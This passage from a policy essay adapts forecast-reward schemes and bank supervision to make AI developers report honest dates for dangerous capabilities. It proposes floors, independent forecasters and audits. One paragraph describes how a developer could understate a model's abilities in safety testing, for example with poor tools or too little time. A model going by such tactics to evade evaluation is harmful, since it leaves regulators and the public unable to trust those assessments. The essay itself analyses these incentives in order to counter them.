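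- If *x* is at least *f*, the reward is *B* + *bf* + *a*(*x* − *f*).
- If *x* is below *f*, the reward is *B* + *bf* − *c*(*f* − *x*).

The scheme requires *a* < *b* < *c*. Because *b* is greater than *a*, a manager who is sure of producing another unit does better by including it in the forecast. A manager who forecasts a unit that the factory certainly won't produce does worse, because *c* is greater than *b*.

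When output is uncertain, a manager who raises the forecast by one small unit gains *b* either way. If output turns out higher than the forecast, the manager loses *a*, because that unit no longer counts as extra, for a net gain of *b* − *a*. If output turns out lower, the manager loses *c*, for a net loss of *c* − *b*.

Let *p* be the probability that output falls below the forecast. The manager should keep raising the forecast until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

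(1 − *p*)(*b* − *a*) = *p*(*c* − *b*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*b* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

The best forecast is therefore the level for which the probability that output falls below it is (*b* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*). With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 5, this probability is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25%.

Suppose the manager thinks output is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 units. There is a 25% chance it will be below 90, so 90 is the best forecast. Excluding the fixed bonus, a forecast of 90 earns the manager 185 on average, while forecasts of 80 and 100 both earn 180, and a forecast of 110 earns 165.

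A regulator could use the same formula for the date when a dangerous AI ability arrives. Suppose a developer saves $2 million in safety spending for each month it pushes its forecast back. The regulator pays it $1 million for each month the ability arrives after the forecast date, and charges it $5 million for each month the ability arrives before. These are the same three numbers, so the developer does best by forecasting the date by which it thinks there is a 25% chance the ability will have arrived. If the regulator raises the charge to $11 million, the best forecast becomes the 10% date, because (2 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 10%.

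But the regulator has to know what a later date is worth to the developer. If safety work costs $6 million a month instead of $2 million, the $11 million charge leads the developer to name its 50% date, because (6 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 50%. If the work costs more than $11 million a month, the developer should name the latest date it can. If investors reward an early date enough that a later one is worth less than $1 million a month, the developer should name the earliest date it can.

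### When early dates pay and when late ones do

AI developers tell many audiences about their forecasts, and different dates help them with different audiences.

| Audience | Date that helps the developer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Early | Large revenues seem closer, which helps justify spending on chips and data centers |
| Recruits | Early | People may want to join before the most important work happens |
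| Policymakers with many other priorities | Early | An urgent technology gets more attention, and its makers get more influence |
| Policymakers considering new duties | Late | New rules seem premature |
| A regulator enforcing a forecast-triggered duty | Late | Expensive safety work can wait |
| A court deciding whether a danger was foreseeable | Late | The company seems to have had less warning |

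Contracts can create other incentives, as OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft did by linking money to the arrival of AGI.

A developer has similar reasons to slant what it says about its existing models. It wants customers to think that a model can do difficult work, but it may want its safety assessment to conclude that the same model can't. Overstating an ability usually requires a claim that customers can check, whereas a developer can understate one just by not testing very hard, for example by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Outsiders may struggle to tell this from honest but mediocre testing.

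Developers can also gain by overstating danger. A frightening forecast makes the technology sound powerful, and it can support rules that a large company can afford but a small rival can't. A company may still be sincere when it warns about its own technology, but a regulator shouldn't assume an early forecast is unbiased just because it sounds like an admission.

At the moment, developers probably make more money by forecasting early dates, because few duties depend on a forecast. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering. If forecasting a date one year later had reduced the price investors paid by 1%, it would have raised about $813 million less. If safety work cost $2 million a month, postponing it for a year would save only $24 million.

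A company's incentives could change quickly under a duty triggered by its own forecasts. Once it had finished raising money, it would care less about investors, and if a safeguard became much more expensive, it would gain more by forecasting a late date. Evidence from banks suggests that the temptation to do so would be greatest when a company was under pressure. An AI developer might be in that position if a safeguard was behind schedule, cash was short and a rival was about to release a better model.

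A regulator can make these conflicting incentives offset each other by requiring a company to give investors and the safety regulator the same forecast, with the same probabilities. Forecasting a late date would then save the company money on safeguards but make it less attractive to investors. The forecast must include probabilities because investors and the safety regulator could interpret a vague date differently.

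Investor lawsuits could discourage some exaggeration, but they wouldn't do much about a company that privately gives its regulator too late a date.

### Why a capability forecast is harder to check

A bank's forecasts can be checked about 250 times a year, but an AI developer crosses a particular capability threshold for the first time only once. If the developer forecasts a 10% chance of crossing it within a year and then does, the developer may have been dishonest or just unlucky.

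More forecasts would make it easier to tell whether a developer's estimates are too low. Suppose a developer makes 20 independent forecasts, each giving an event a 10% chance. If 10% is correct, five or more of the events will happen only about 4% of the time. If the true chance is 30%, five or more will happen about 76% of the time. A regulator could collect that many forecasts by asking about smaller milestones, such as a model's score on a particular hacking test in six months.

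Such forecasts wouldn't be independent, though, because one breakthrough in training could make a dozen of them wrong at once, just as one market shock can cause ten exceptions at a bank. A developer could also forecast the small milestones honestly, build a good record, and bias only the forecast that triggers an expensive duty.

A developer also has much more control over the outcome than a bank does over the markets. It decides how much computing power to buy, when to train its next model and when to test it. If it has forecast a late date, it can make the forecast come true by slowing down, which is fine, or by putting off the test, which is not. If a regulator rewarded accuracy alone, a developer that had forecast an early date might even speed up to meet it, and no safety rule should reward a company for reaching a dangerous ability on schedule.

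Measurement is another difficulty. Even for trading losses, which are sums of money, the Basel Committee had to consider whether to count fees and trades made during the day, since banks' models weren't designed to predict them. AI thresholds leave much more room for dispute. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex required, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold that the company said it hadn't. A developer facing a large penalty if a capability arrived earlier than forecast would have a strong reason to deny that it had arrived. The regulator would have to define the test beforehand and have someone other than the developer run it.

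The hardest problem is the size of the penalty. Suppose a developer saves $24 million by pushing its forecast for an ability back a year. As in the example at the start, this raises the chance that the ability arrives before its safeguard from 10% to 50%. If the developer is fined only in the extra 40% of cases, the fine has to exceed $24 million / 0.40 = $60 million to make the later forecast unprofitable, but California's maximum penalty is $1 million.

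A company cannot pay more than it is worth, and a fine would not undo the harm even if a legislature raised it to $60 million or $6 billion. Bank capital is more useful because banks must hold it before losses occur. The equivalent for an AI developer is a safeguard that is finished before harm occurs.

### Floors, independent forecasts and audits

A floor is the simplest remedy. Suppose an independent forecast gives a 10% chance that a developer will reach a dangerous ability within 12 months. The rule could set the safeguard's deadline at the date when the developer's own forecast reaches 10%, but no more than three months after the independent date. If the developer forecasts 6 or 14 months, the safeguard is due in that month. If it forecasts 30 months, the safeguard is due in month 15.

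This rule has the same weaknesses as the floor for banks. A developer can still forecast a date a few months later than it really expects, and one with an excellent reason to expect a much later date has to prepare too soon. The second problem is usually less harmful. More seriously, the independent forecast may itself be far too late, so every developer should also maintain some basic protections regardless of any forecast.

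Independent forecasters know less than the developer about its unreleased models, but they don't have to pay for its safeguards, so Weitzman's scheme suits them better than it suits the developer. A regulator could pay outside experts under the scheme and choose *a*, *b* and *c* to get their 10% dates. An expert with no other stake in the answer would have little reason to distort it. The regulator would have to exclude people who own shares in AI companies or whose careers depend on a particular answer.

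The regulator could also ask several developers about the same event, as Plosser and Santos did with banks that held the same loans. It could ask them all when *any* company will first complete a specified hacking task, since honest answers about when each company will do so itself may differ. A developer whose answers were always later than the rest would deserve a closer look. An anonymous survey like the one the EU has considered wouldn't let the regulator identify that developer. Companies might also copy what they expect others to answer, a risk that Plosser and Santos raise about banks, so the regulator should collect all the answers before publishing any.

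Audits can uncover information that outside forecasters don't have, but they don't fully solve the problem either. German supervisors had to approve banks' models before the banks could use them, but the estimates were still too low. Many of those banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, far too many for a supervisor to check thoroughly. Someone auditing an AI developer would have a better chance of checking a one-page forecast and a short list of assumptions.

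In the German study, banks' interest rates predicted defaults better than the estimates they gave their regulator, because a bank loses money if it charges a risky borrower too little. An AI developer likewise has to commit money based on what it really expects, so an auditor could check its forecast against its internal plans and the launch dates it has privately promised to customers.

The auditor should be most suspicious when a developer moves a forecast date later shortly before it has to start expensive work. The yellow zone for banks offers a good rule here. The original deadline would stand unless the developer could justify its new forecast. An honest developer with good evidence could still get more time, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone had lied.
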